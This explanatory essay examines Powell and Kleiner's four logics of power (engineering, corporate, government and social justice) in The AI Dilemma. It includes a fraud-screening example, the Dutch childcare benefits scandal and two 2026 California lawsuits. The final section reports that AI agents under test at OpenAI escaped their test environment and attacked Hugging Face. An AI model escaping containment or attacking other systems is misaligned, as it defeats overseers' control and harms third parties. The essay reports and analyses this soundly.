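# The four logics of power in Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner's The AI Dilemma

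## The book and what its authors mean by a logic of power

*The AI Dilemma: 7 Principles for Responsible Technology* is a book by Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner about how companies, governments and the public should handle artificial intelligence. Berrett-Koehler published it in August 2023. Powell and Kleiner argue that four ways of thinking, which they call logics of power, shape decisions about AI. Engineering logic is the view of the people who build the systems, corporate logic is the view of owners and managers, government logic is the view of public authorities, and social justice logic puts people's rights first. They say AI can deserve trust only if the people making decisions about it consider all four logics together.

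Powell founded and manages Kleiner Powell International, a New York consultancy, and has advised large companies and governments on the responsible use of AI. Kleiner is a writer and editor who works on management, scenarios and strategy. Both teach at New York University.

### From a thesis on self-regulation to a book

Powell went back to university in 2017 after years in the technology industry. At Columbia she wrote a sociology thesis that the trade publication SupplyChainBrain lists as "The Limits and Possibilities in the Self-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence". Self-regulation here means that companies set and enforce their own rules for AI without any law compelling them. Kleiner told the podcast Imaginize World that Powell examined in her thesis whether companies could be trusted to do this, and that "the short answer was no".

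In CXOTalk's *Building Ethical AI* (2024), an interview with the industry analyst Michael Krigsman, Powell said that in 2017 every other company was writing its own principles of responsible technology. She compared these documents to find what they had in common, and tested her hypothesis on the engineers she knew around the world in business, government and nonprofit work. Much of what the companies had written struck her as greenwashing because they had no real way of putting it into practice, but she objected less to the content. By her account, what the documents shared became the book's seven principles.

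Powell argues that companies fail to keep their own rules because the pressures on them pile up as they grow. A start-up has to scale, then please its investors, then perhaps the stock market, all while staying ahead of competitors. Each pressure leads to some compromise that it did not have to make at the beginning. Kleiner adds a case in which the problem was legal liability. Someone scanning social media for a client wrote programs that found predatory behaviour, hate speech and the targeting of minors, and asked whether the client wanted to track it. The client said no, because knowing would make it legally liable, and wanted a system that would keep it from ever hearing of such things.

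This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't fully support the authors' conclusions. Powell's engineers were her own contacts, so their testimony is better evidence of how engineers describe their work than of how common any attitude is. The two authors also differ in how strongly they state the result. Powell told CXOTalk that big technology companies "literally cannot" regulate themselves. Kleiner says only that their record "is not great", and adds that in some ways we still have to rely on self-regulation. He explains the dilemma of the title as whether governments should regulate AI quickly and forcefully or let companies find their own path. He finds neither option fully acceptable.

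The thesis became a book more or less by chance. Powell showed it to Kleiner while he was working on a series of books. It turned out to be the only title in the series that the publisher wanted, and Powell asked him to co-author it. According to TechTarget, which interviewed both authors, the book also draws on Powell's consulting work at Intel, and they revised it after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

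### Triple-A systems and the seven principles

Powell and Kleiner use the term "artificial intelligence" because the public does, but their own name for the technology is Triple-A systems. Powell (2023) explains the three A's in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the slides of a talk from the autumn after publication. The systems are autonomous because they can perform tasks in complex environments without constant human guidance, adaptive because they can improve by learning from experience, and algorithmic because software code manages what they do.

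The expansion of "Triple-A" varies. The Kirkus review of *The AI Dilemma* quotes it as "algorithmic, autonomous, and automated", and Powell's website has "autonomous and automated algorithmic systems". Both use "automated" where the slides have "adaptive". The difference matters only in borderline cases. For example, a fixed formula that scores loan applicants is automated but never learns, so it would not be a Triple-A system under the slides' wording.

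The Kirkus reviewer also quotes a more important word, "sociotechnical". On this view, Triple-A systems "depend just as much on human and social elements as on the technology". If the people who commission, build, sell and oversee a system are part of it, then their reasoning helps determine how it behaves, and a book about AI needs some account of that reasoning, which the four logics are meant to provide.

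The seven principles are instructions to the same people:

1. Be intentional about risk to humans, and not only when reducing the risk is cheap or convenient.
2. Open the closed box, so that people other than the engineers can find out how a system works.
3. Reclaim data rights for people.
4. Confront and question bias.
5. Hold stakeholders accountable.
6. Favor loosely coupled systems, in which a failure in one part does not spread to the rest.
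7. Embrace creative friction, the authors' term for productive disagreement among people with different views.

According to Berrett-Koehler's description of *The AI Dilemma*, the first four of the book's seven principles concern AI systems themselves, and the last three concern the organisations that make them.

The four logics come before all of this, in a chapter that leads up to the first principle. Berrett-Koehler has put the chapter online as *Four Logics of Power*. Powell and Kleiner open it with Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist who helped invent the gene-editing method CRISPR. In 2015, five years before she shared a Nobel Prize for it, she called for a worldwide conversation about its use that would not be left to scientists. Powell and Kleiner then discuss the rules that governments and others have proposed for AI, including the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights,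 the European Union's AI Act (then still a proposal) and several frameworks going back to 2018 or earlier. These all seem to take the four logics into account, "at least implicitly".

The claim is worded modestly, and it needs to be, because Powell and Kleiner do not show, for any one framework, which clauses reflect which logic. A counterexample would also be hard to find, because any rule about a product that engineers build, companies sell and officials supervise, and that can hurt members of the public, will touch on all four logics somewhere. So the claim works better as a way of sorting what the frameworks contain than as a finding about what their drafters intended.

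### What a logic of power is

Powell and Kleiner write in the chapter that each logic represents "a different priority and way of thinking about the issues". Speaking to Imaginize World, Kleiner explained the idea by asking how someone is thinking when they make a decision about AI, and where that thinking comes from. A logic of power, then, is a way of reasoning about AI, with its own priorities, that guides the decisions of those who hold it.

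The priorities determine what a person puts first when they can't have everything. They usually come from whom the person answers to. A manager answers to shareholders, and an official answers to the people of a jurisdiction. The person's decisions follow reasonably enough from there, which is presumably why Powell and Kleiner write of logics and not of attitudes or prejudices. For example, a manager who hurries a product to market may be reasoning well from the premise that the company must grow.

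"Power" is the vaguer word in "logic of power." Powell and Kleiner do not define it in the chapter, and they explain why a logic is one of power in only one case. Corporate leaders, they say, make decisions that raise shareholder value because that is their job, and "as a result" theirs is a logic of power. Power here seems to mean the authority to decide. Powell meant something different when she told CXOTalk that the better you can put yourself in the shoes of the other logics, the more sway you will have. Social justice logic fits this sense of power as influence more easily, since the people who press it on a company from outside have no authority to decide anything there.

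The four logics are not four kinds of people, although the Kirkus reviewer lists them as the engineer, the activist, the corporate leader and the governmental leader. The authors encourage this reading by describing engineering logic through a portrait of a sought-after engineer. But one of their own interviewees shows that a logic is not a job. Casey Cerretani is an AI systems engineer and executive who has run teams of hundreds of developers at large technology companies. He says of work, "The task is to do the thing that the customer is asking for," and anything else may count as noise. Yet when the authors ask whether he ever thinks about how people will use what he builds, he answers that one can quickly imagine nefarious uses, that this "certainly challenges me", and that his organisations discuss it little.

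So Cerretani holds two logics. Engineering logic governs what he does at work, while a concern that belongs to social justice logic stays private. Powell and Kleiner also separate his private feelings about social justice from the reasoning of the companies that employ him. They report that social justice logic deeply motivates some of the other systems engineers they interviewed. Such cases put some strain on the definition, because a logic that a person sincerely holds may guide none of their decisions at work if the workplace has no room for it.

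A logic differs from an interest group because people who share a logic may be rivals, whereas members of an interest group want the same outcome and organise to get it. Powell compares OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022 to be first to market, with Google, which held back its own chatbot until the following February because it had billions of existing users whose trust it could lose. She does not present this as an example of a shared logic, but it is a good one. Both companies were weighing their market position, and they made opposite decisions because their positions differed.

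People are stakeholders because of what a system can do to them or what they have to answer for. Someone whom a facial recognition system mistakes for a criminal has a stake in that system even if they have never thought about AI, whereas holding a logic requires some thought.

More basically, an ethical principle such as "Hold stakeholders accountable" is an instruction that people can fail to follow, while corporate logic is a description of how some people in fact reason. The authors insist that none of the four logics is "inherently right or wrong". Relatedly, Powell dislikes the word "ethics" in connection with technology because she always wants to know whose ethics it is. The authors are not entirely neutral, though. Later in the same chapter they call corporate logic "inherently narrow", and they use no such phrase for the other three. Social justice logic also includes a moral demand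 that people's rights come before efficiency and profit. A writer can describe that demand without endorsing it, but a reader who accepts it is unlikely to regard the other logics as equally good starting points.

### Institutional logics in sociology

Sociologists had been using a similar expression for almost forty years when the book came out. Robert Alford and Roger Friedland introduced the term "institutional logic" in 1985 for the contradictory practices and beliefs they saw in capitalism, state bureaucracy and democracy. In a 1991 essay, they named five core institutions of Western society: the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the family and religion. They argued that each has a central logic, from which people take their motives and even their sense of who they are. In *Institutional Logics*, a survey of the research that followed, Thornton and Ocasio (2008) repeat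 their 1999 definition of these logics as "socially constructed, historical patterns" of the material practices, assumptions, values, beliefs and rules with which people make their living, organise time and space, and give meaning to their social reality.

Sociologists who studied American health care found the logics of the market, the democratic state and the medical profession at work in it together, much as Powell and Kleiner find several logics in AI. Thornton later revised the list of institutions to markets, corporations, professions, states, families and religions. Corporate, government and engineering logic all have plausible counterparts on the revised list, but social justice logic has none. The nearest thing to it is democracy, on the older list.

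It is unclear whether Powell and Kleiner took the idea from this literature. They name none of these sociologists in the text of their chapter and do not use the phrase "institutional logic". The paragraph that introduces the four logics has no endnote, and the accompanying figure is credited to Kleiner Powell International. Kleiner has said that the logics underlay Powell's thinking as she put the work together, but he mentioned no theorist. Powell studied sociology, but that alone is not evidence of borrowing.

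The two ideas also differ. Friedland (2012) looks back on the 1991 essay as an attack on "interest and power as the only rubrics by which to parse the social". He sees institutional logics as a corrective to explanations based on power, whereas Powell and Kleiner call theirs logics of power. Thornton and Ocasio do not assume in advance that any one logic is the main cause of what happens in a case. Powell and Kleiner go further and assert that in AI today "none of the four logics are in control".

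The largest difference is how far a person can step outside a logic. Powell and Kleiner write for a reader who can look at all four, learn to appreciate each, and then decide. Thornton and Ocasio start from what sociologists call embedded agency, the assumption that the prevailing logics both enable and limit what people want and how they pursue it. On this view, Cerretani understands social justice logic well enough, but the practices and rules he works within give him no way to use it. Friedland and Alford thought people could still bring about change, because institutions contradict one another and people can use what they have learned from one to remake another.

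## What each logic values and how it weighs risk

### Engineering logic

The systems engineers Powell and Kleiner interviewed described three priorities. The first is the customer, meaning the company that buys or licenses the technology, and engineers say they are "customer-obsessed". The second is the technical challenge, ideally an interesting problem that only a handful of other people in the world could solve. Depending on the engineer, the third may be the people who will use the product or feel its effects.

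The order matters because the end user is often not the customer. When a hospital licenses a program that ranks patients by urgency, the hospital is the customer and the patients are among the end users. An engineer who gives the hospital what it asked for has succeeded, whether or not the ranking is fair to the patients. Other parts of the firm, such as interface design, customer service, public relations and the legal department, become responsible for the patients. Some of these mostly handle complaints, so they get involved after the engineers have settled the design.

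Kleiner described engineers more sympathetically to Imaginize World. He said they are loyal, as craftsmen are, to the quality of their work and to the people who pay for it. He respects this professionalism, but said it "does not include consideration of outcomes". Software engineers have no equivalent of the Hippocratic oath, and nobody certifies them the way authorities certify the engineer responsible for a bridge. Regulators do require evidence of safety for some software, such as programs in airliners and pacemakers, before anyone can use it.

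Engineers notice defects more readily than other risks, and they usually respond by releasing the software and repairing it. Kleiner explains that nobody can write a bug-free program from the start, so engineers have to test it in the real world. There they find out what it is good for, including uses they never expected, which he calls part of the joy of software. He says this is great "unless the unintended consequences start to affect people".

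Testing in real use works well when failures do little harm and someone reports them. If a word processor crashes, the person using it knows at once. But if a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may never learn that it made a mistake, or even that a program was involved, so the engineers don't hear about the mistake and can't fix it. Kleiner told SupplyChainBrain that managing risk effectively means "building risk avoidance into what we do". The article contrasts this with fixing problems as they arise, while driverless cars lose their Wi-Fi connection, obstruct emergency vehicles or get stuck in wet cement.

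### Corporate logic

Corporate logic serves a company's owners, and success means profit, growth, new business and an advantage over competitors. Kleiner adds that a business has to survive and keep its people "solvent and employed", which he thinks is great as long as others don't suffer for it. When Michael Krigsman of CXOTalk suggested that companies' decisions about risk were self-serving, Powell asked what else he would expect, saying that companies have a fiduciary duty to make money for shareholders. But American courts give directors wide discretion over how to serve shareholders, so this duty rarely forces a company to take a particular risk with the public.

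Managers who reason this way notice the harms that come back to the company, such as fines, lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. Kleiner doubts that fear for a company's reputation will protect the public. He has worked with companies that had very lofty ideals, and says the wish for a good name is generally too weak to withstand other pressures, including the desire of a company's core group for wealth and status.

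Growth makes this worse. Casey Cerretani, an engineering executive and the chapter's main source, says that a company growing by 70% a year to meet its customers' needs does not "go back and do a lot of housekeeping". Powell and Kleiner explain that he means "housekeeping" to include any concern for the technology's harm to vulnerable people.

Powell and Kleiner also describe how a warning can fail to reach a company's senior executives. An engineer notices a problem unrelated to what the customer wants at the moment. In many technical teams, graphic specialists prepare the charts and slides for senior executives, and they may include only what they think the project's sponsors want to hear. The executives then decide without the warning, though nobody has lied. Powell and Kleiner think the resulting risk is greatest for vulnerable groups, but that it may also affect employees and could even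 cause some companies to fail.

This account is plausible, but Powell and Kleiner give no example of a warning lost in this way, and the same thing could happen in a ministry or a large charity. It's also not clear that corporate logic is to blame. A company that might collapse because its executives never heard about a problem is serving its shareholders badly, so a manager who applied corporate logic consistently would want to hear bad news.

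Even when managers have the information, corporate logic doesn't determine how cautious they should be. The same logic could lead OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT and Google to hold back Bard, its own chatbot. Most people had never heard of OpenAI, so it had little reputation to lose, and by Powell's account the company got 100 million users in two months. Google had long had similar algorithms, but even when it released Bard, it did so in stages, first to developers, then to business people, and eventually to others who signed up or had the right connections.

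Both companies could have been following the same rule of releasing a product when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and they could even have agreed on how likely an embarrassing failure was. Google would still have had more reason to wait because a failure would have harmed it more.

Powell calls Google's release "much more responsible", but she attributes its caution to how much Google could lose, and that caution didn't last. Once ChatGPT was out, waiting became risky too, and Google launched Bard within about three months. Powell says Google "flubbed" the launch because it wasn't ready, and that a second attempt some weeks later failed to capture the public's imagination. She is inferring both companies' reasoning from what they did, though. OpenAI is also an awkward example of corporate logic because a nonprofit controlled it at the time, and Powell says she doesn't expect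 a nonprofit to behave like a company.

### Government logic

Government logic serves a nation or some smaller jurisdiction. Powell and Kleiner say that its top priorities under any political system are protecting the jurisdiction from outside forces and providing support and public services to its citizens. Powell puts "law and order" first in her slides, and says people who hold this view value technology as a way to track, serve and protect people and institutions. Success is a population that is safe and decently served, although a government can easily track people without serving them.

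A government is unusual because it uses AI, invests in it, regulates it, and may develop its own systems. As an investor, it wants the industry to grow, but as a regulator, it has to restrain the same companies. As a user, it becomes responsible for a system's mistakes and has a reason to play them down. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government used predictive software to pick out supposed fraudsters and ruined thousands of families, causing the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent.

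Governments first notice threats to security and public order, and politicians also notice threats to themselves. Powell and Kleiner say politicians worry about AI because automated systems can manipulate public opinion, and therefore see regulation as inevitable. But politicians can also use these systems against their rivals. Kirkus Reviews lists both partisan gain and the national interest among government leaders' motives. These motives can conflict, since a party in power may prefer rules that protect the state but don't restrict its own campaign tools.

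Kleiner also points to a practical weakness. A government needs experts to regulate a technology but can't pay them as well as private industry does, so it always worries about being left behind. Instead, it has the force of law. He says this is fine if the government is trustworthy, which leaves open what should happen when it isn't. Cerretani thinks regulating companies is the government's job. That may be right, but it is also a convenient view for an engineering executive, because it places responsibility for the end user entirely outside the company.

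### Social justice logic

Powell and Kleiner define social justice logic partly as putting people ahead of "efficiency, profit, security, and control". That list includes the main concern of each of the other three logics. Engineers prioritize efficiency, companies prioritize profit, and governments prioritize security and control. Powell draws a similar contrast in her slides, where engineers value technology as a way to solve human and technological problems, while those who hold social justice logic value people as a way to solve the same problems.

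This logic serves everyone a system affects, especially people who have been marginalised in the past. A system succeeds if it is responsible to all of them and gives them a voice. Kleiner told Imaginize World that the question is what will happen to people and who is looking out for them. He mentions people who could lose their homes, livelihoods or children, and people who don't know a system is mistreating them because they have no chance to question it. These are the harms that engineers testing software in real use are most likely to miss.

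Advocates make their case through petitions, walkouts, leaks, whistleblowing and the press. These methods mostly work after someone has made a decision, and they depend on somebody finding out about it. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, says in the chapter that "the burden is on us, the public," to prove that algorithms cause harm. She wants to put it "on the companies who profit from using them".

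The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. Today a person who suspects that an algorithm has treated them unfairly must discover that a company used one, find out how it works, and show that it caused the harm. The company holds most of the evidence and wins if the person can't get it. Under O'Neil's rule, the company would have to produce the evidence or stop using the system. Drug makers already follow a similar rule, since they must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. The drawback is that patients wait longer for useful drugs. Someone also has to decide how much proof is enough, because no company can prove that its product will never hurt anyone.

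Powell and Kleiner don't say what people who hold this logic overlook. It is most likely the harm of not using a system, which is hard to see because people rarely know that the system would have helped them. Giving everyone a voice also doesn't settle what to do when the people affected disagree.

### The two-by-two grid

Kleiner (2023), in *Beyond Accounting*, the slides of an October talk for accountants, arranged the four logics on a grid. One axis separates private from public, and the other individual from institutional. He calls corporate logic "business logic", his and Powell's other name for it.

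| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | Engineering logic | Social justice logic |
| **Institutional** | Business logic | Government logic |

Figure 1 in the book, titled "The Four Logics of Power", is probably the same grid. Powell and Kleiner don't mention either axis in the chapter's text, but in a February 2024 Goodreads review, Ganesh Subramanian describes the book's four centres of power as "institutional Vs individual and public vs private". This supports the axes, but Subramanian doesn't say where each logic falls on them.

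Kleiner's slides don't define the grid's axes, and the meaning of "individual" is unclear, since engineers work in teams and activists stage walkouts in groups. Perhaps the word refers to where the reasoning comes from. A manager or an official reasons from a role that someone else could hold, while an engineer's pride in the work and an activist's sense of justice are their own. On this reading, the grid fits the four logics well, except that the engineers' first priority, the paying customer, belongs more naturally in the institutional row.

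### One screening tool and four numbers

The following example is invented, and Powell and Kleiner did not apply their framework to it. A company sells a public agency a tool that screens benefit claims for fraud. The tool screens 100,000 claims, each from a different person, and 1% of them are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
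|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent claims** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Honest claims** | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The tool is right about 900 fraudulent claims and 94,050 honest ones, a total of 94,950 out of 100,000, or about 95%. Yet 4,950 of the 5,850 people it flags, about 85%, are innocent. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the honest produces far more false alarms than there are frauds.

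An engineer would probably look first at the 95%, because it measures how well the tool performs the task the customer set. It is a poor measure here, since a program that cleared every claim would be right 99% of the time and catch no fraud. A good engineer would know this and look at the 90% of fraud caught, but that figure also leaves out the innocent people.

A manager at the company would look at the 94,150 claims that the agency's staff no longer have to check, because the company is selling that saving. An official responsible for public money would look first at the 900 frauds caught, then at the 100 missed. The official also has a duty to serve the 4,950 honest people, but may not think of them as a group until they complain. Someone who holds social justice logic would start with those 4,950 and ask what happens to them next. If a caseworker rings them with a question, the harm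 is small, but if the agency stops their payments until they prove their innocence, some may be unable to pay the rent. O'Neil's rule would prevent the second outcome, because a flag that is wrong 85% of the time proves very little.

People might also disagree about how to adjust the tool. Suppose the engineers could make it flag only 2.5% of honest claims, but it would then catch only 80% of the fraud. The agency would miss 100 more frauds and wrongly flag 2,475 fewer honest people. The tool would be right more often, about 97% of the time, so the engineer and the activist might both prefer it, but an official whose minister had promised to stamp out fraud might not. Arithmetic can't determine how many wrongful accusations are as bad as one undetected fraud.

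### The calculus of intentional risk

The authors' method for weighing considerations like these is the calculus of intentional risk. It belongs to the book's first principle, under which an organisation should keep looking for ways both to realise a technology's potential and to reduce the harm it may do to people where it is in use. Kleiner Powell International's *AI Advisory*, a description of the authors' consulting services, lists five factors:

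1. Damage to the organisation's reputation in the worst case of harm to people.
2. The benefits of a good outcome, "in commercial and societal terms".
3. Fines and penalties under new laws such as the European Union's AI Act.
4. Revenue lost by failing to release the product.
5. Possible gains from alternative businesses and approaches.

The consultants rate each factor by how serious and how likely its consequences are. This gives a range of possible gains and losses, which they combine into scenarios, each with a level of risk. In *Juliette Powell keynote speaker*, the Global Speakers Bureau, which promotes Powell's talks, likens the detailed part of this work to that of insurance actuaries. But a company with a new kind of AI system usually lacks the records of thousands of similar cases that actuaries can draw on, so its estimates of likelihood will be closer to guesses.

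Powell's main complaint is that companies analyse the risks and benefits of their technology separately from those of the business as a whole. She told CXOTalk that every company that had consulted her firm in the past year did this. She estimated that a fine under the AI Act could reach 6% or 7% of a company's annual revenue, before any damages. Directors who never see the technical team's analysis can't weigh a loss of that size against their other plans.

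Benefits to society count directly in the list of factors, but harm to people appears only as damage to the organisation's reputation. In the screening example, suppose that each of the 4,950 innocent people loses $2,000, a total of $9.9 million. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost it $20 million, its expected reputational loss is $2 million. That figure would stay the same if the claimants lost twice as much, unless their losses made a scandal more likely or more expensive. It would fall to zero if the company were sure that nobody would ever find out.

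Listing harm this way is defensible because the clients are businesses, and a board may act on a threat to its reputation when it would ignore an appeal to its conscience. But this version of the calculus mostly expresses corporate logic, with government logic present as a source of fines. In her slides, Powell adds a question that isn't among the five factors: "What are you NOT willing to do to make money?" The answer sets a limit that other gains can't outweigh. The company in the example might refuse to sell its tool to any agency that stops payments before a caseworker has checked the claim, which would protect the 4,950 whether or not a scandal was likely.

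## Where the logics conflict

### Inside a company

The conflict that Powell and Kleiner describe in most detail is between social justice and the drive for efficiency inside large technology companies. Several people in Big Tech told them that conversations about this "never happen" there. Casey Cerretani, the engineering executive, calls this "the big missing gap". In the chapter that Berrett-Koehler put online, he says the missing conversation is as much ethical as technological.

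Some engineers like Cerretani report directly to the chief executive or the head of finance, so they might seem well placed to start that conversation. Cerretani blames "the gung-ho race to get the technology in place". The 70% growth that left no time for "housekeeping" was in Microsoft's cloud business, and he says Amazon's was growing at a similar rate. He overstates Amazon's growth, since its cloud revenue rose by about 30% to 40% a year between 2019 and 2022, but even that is fast for such a large business.

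Sometimes the silence is deliberate. One client told a programmer not to track predatory behaviour on social media, for fear of being liable. Kleiner told Imaginize World that Powell had come across "lots and lots" of similar cases, but he didn't name the companies.

The client's reasoning makes sense under some laws. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but doesn't require them to look for it. A company that searches therefore takes on duties that a company that doesn't search can avoid. The programmer's worry belongs to social justice logic and the client's caution to corporate logic, but lawmakers trying to protect the public gave the client a reason to stay ignorant. They could remove that reason by holding companies responsible for what they should have known.

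Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, has taken the opposite approach, at least on paper. Its licence forbids certain uses of the software. Kleiner remembers these as including military uses and the surveillance of ethnic groups, while Powell remembers images of child abuse. Powell told CXOTalk that she welcomed the rules but would have expected them from the beginning. Kleiner wonders whether Salesforce would cut off a paying customer, which would mean overriding the first priority of both its engineers and its managers.

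Powell and Kleiner think these conflicts make companies more secretive. Raising a problem openly would force executives to choose between the values involved, and the discussion would slow the company down. Many companies therefore "intensify secrecy," which spares their leaders the choice. Some engineers who have noticed the problem try to change the company from within and find that it takes criticism badly. They may then go to the press or become public critics, while others who want to restrain the risk look to the government.

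The evidence for this sequence is thin. The one engineer Powell and Kleiner name is Tristan Harris, who left Google and now criticises the industry in talks, interviews and a podcast. His career shows that engineers can take their objections outside the company, but not that secrecy drove him to do so. Powell's conversation with one major company came with a lifetime non-disclosure agreement, but companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for such agreements. Whistleblowing also can't do much about the kind of ignorance Kleiner's client wanted, because an employee can't leak a report that the company never let anybody write.

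### Companies, governments and advocates

Powell told CXOTalk that Silicon Valley and the government have collaborated a lot, but that there has been less collaboration between corporations and social justice, because the two are "often at odds". She gave no examples, so this is best taken as the impression of a consultant who has worked with companies and governments.

The two-by-two grid in Kleiner's slides seems to imply that companies should find officials easier to deal with than activists, although neither author draws this inference. Business logic shares the institutional row with government logic but shares neither a row nor a column with social justice logic. The inference assumes that people cooperate more easily when their logics share a row or column.

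Engineering and government logic don't share an axis either, so engineers and officials should also be at odds. The evidence for this is mixed. Adapting a saying by the free software activist John Gilmore, Powell and Kleiner write that automated systems "interpret regulation as damage and route around it". That suggests conflict, but Cerretani thinks regulating companies is the government's job, and governments buy a great deal of what engineers build.

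Money and compulsion explain the pattern better. A government can sign a large contract with a company, fine it, or change the law. An advocacy group can usually do none of these, so a company loses little by ignoring it until the press takes an interest. This would be true whatever the grid's axes were, and it also explains why engineers work with governments.

Cooperation between companies and governments is not always good for the public either. Powell describes technology companies that ask Congress for regulation and then offer to teach lawmakers how to regulate, because lawmakers "really don't understand the technology". Lawmakers may indeed lack that understanding, but if they learn about a technology mainly from the people selling it, they may also adopt the sellers' view of its risks.

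### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the government caused the harm that people expect it to restrain when they turn to it for protection. The fullest recent account of what happened to the children is *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), a report by the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen on the families who lost them.

In 2005 the Dutch government introduced a childcare allowance to help parents work or study. Parents were responsible for the accuracy of their data, even when a childcare centre or childminder had supplied it. As politicians grew more worried about benefit fraud, tougher laws took effect in 2013 and 2014. The tax authority, which paid the allowance, ended up with a very complicated system of rules and controls. Officials treated even small administrative errors as evidence of fraud and gave parents no chance to defend themselves. The authority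 stopped the allowances of thousands of parents and demanded back what it had already paid.

One mother in The Hague, whom the newspaper *De Telegraaf* called Janet, had to repay €40,000 within two years. She became depressed, the authorities took her son away, and she had no contact with him for four months.

Kleiner told Imaginize World that 26,000 people had to return benefits and that 1,500 children were forcibly separated from their parents. Both figures are now too low. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026). They had received an average of about €40,400 each, or roughly €1.8 billion altogether. In a July letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) accepted that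 press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions. *Motie van het lid Mathlouti* (Mathlouti, 2026), a parliamentary motion from April, put the number of children affected in any way at about 120,000.

The number of children removed from their homes is harder to establish. The first three counts below appear in the commission's report, and the last comes from EenVandaag's 2 December news report, *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026).

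| Count | What it covers | Children removed |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Netherlands, October 2021 | Forced removals, 2015–2020 | 1,115 |
| Statistics Netherlands, April 2023 | Forced removals, January 2015–June 2022 | 2,090 |
| Justice ministry, December 2024 | Removals that a judge authorised, dates unknown | 3,532 |
| Recent estimates, December 2026 | Not specified | Almost 5,000 |

The official counts leave out "voluntary" removals, which some parents agreed to only because they expected their children to be removed by force otherwise. But the ministry's list has no dates, so some of its 3,532 children may have left home before the tax authority pursued their parents. The list also includes children who went to live with the other parent or with people the family knew.

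The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal did so much damage that it eventually led to a child's removal. Many of these families had lived quietly before. This is strong evidence about the 35 children and 64 parents in its formal interviews, but weaker evidence about the thousands of other cases. The commission wanted to compare the families' circumstances before and after the scandal, but Statistics Netherlands wouldn't provide the data.

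Kleiner also overstates the software's role. He describes "an AI-based program" that predicted who would commit fraud and picked out single parents, people with more than one job, and immigrants, particularly from Morocco and Turkey. The tax authority did use a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and for some years the model counted the lack of Dutch nationality against an applicant. The government has since acknowledged institutional racism at the authority. But officials reviewed the high-scoring applications, and the commission blames the scandal on the fraud laws, the rules and the controls.

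The model helped officials choose whom to investigate, and the rules determined what happened to those people. A perfectly fair model would have spread investigations more evenly, but the same rules would still have ruined parents over clerical errors. With milder rules, a biased model would have put some parents through an unfair inspection, which is wrong but doesn't usually make anyone lose their home.

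In terms of the four logics, this was largely a conflict within government logic, between protecting public money and serving citizens. The officials who recovered the money were doing what parliament wanted, and a later parliamentary inquiry examined parliament's own part in it. Social justice logic came from outside government, from parents and interest groups who complained for years without effect until journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws took up the story in 2018. Even then, Janet's story passed almost unnoticed in 2020. Politicians began asking about the removed children only in September 2021, after a newspaper column about another mother.

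Kleiner concludes that governments' rules for AI, and their own uses of it, are as good or as bad as the people making the decisions. That is true, but it gives too little weight to the fact that several public bodies were making decisions in this case. The tax authority did the harm, and other bodies exposed or punished parts of it. The parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. When the minister asked two inspectorates to investigate the removals, several parties objected that the inspectorates would be judging their own work, and he eventually agreed to an independent commission. A framework with one logic for all public authority can't easily explain why some of these bodies corrected what others had done.

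In her 2023 slides, Powell wrote that the Dutch government "was not fully held accountable" for its system's false positives. She had a point, since Mark Rutte went on to lead the next cabinet after his own resigned. Van Arendonk (2026), in *Rechter oordeelt*, reports that a court in The Hague has since found, in an interim judgment, that the State acted unlawfully towards one victim's children and could have foreseen the harm that years of recovering the allowance would do to them. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have asked the government about the ruling, which they understand as making the State liable for the children's losses.

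Secrecy has been a problem here too. The tax authority labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and some who were refused compensation suspect that its systems still label them this way. On 25 November, the same day as the Hague ruling, the country's highest administrative court ordered the benefits agency to disclose more in such cases, according to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026).

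The children are still waiting for an explanation, and only 5% of them have gone back to their parents. About 300 have asked parliament to have their files reassessed, and EenVandaag reports that the University of Groningen has been ready to reassess them since 2022. The government is considering a trial with a limited number of files next year. Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026) reports that the government plans to apologise to the children in January.

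### Two lawsuits in November 2026

In two California lawsuits, people use one logic's tools to argue from another logic. Powell and Kleiner's book came out three years earlier, and the interpretation that follows is not theirs.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public and endangering it by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

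Bonta argues from government logic, since his case is about public safety and obedience to the law. He attributes OpenAI's conduct to corporate logic. "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," he wrote in a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Cerretani says something similar about the gung-ho race, but Cerretani was explaining why nobody had time to think, while Bonta wants a court to penalise that conduct.

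Engineering logic may also explain part of it. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it trains its models and experiments on them. A company in a hurry might do that, but so might a careful engineer, because a test with the safeguards switched on won't show everything a model can do. The state's case is stronger on the containment and monitoring of the tests, which a careful engineer would also want to get right.

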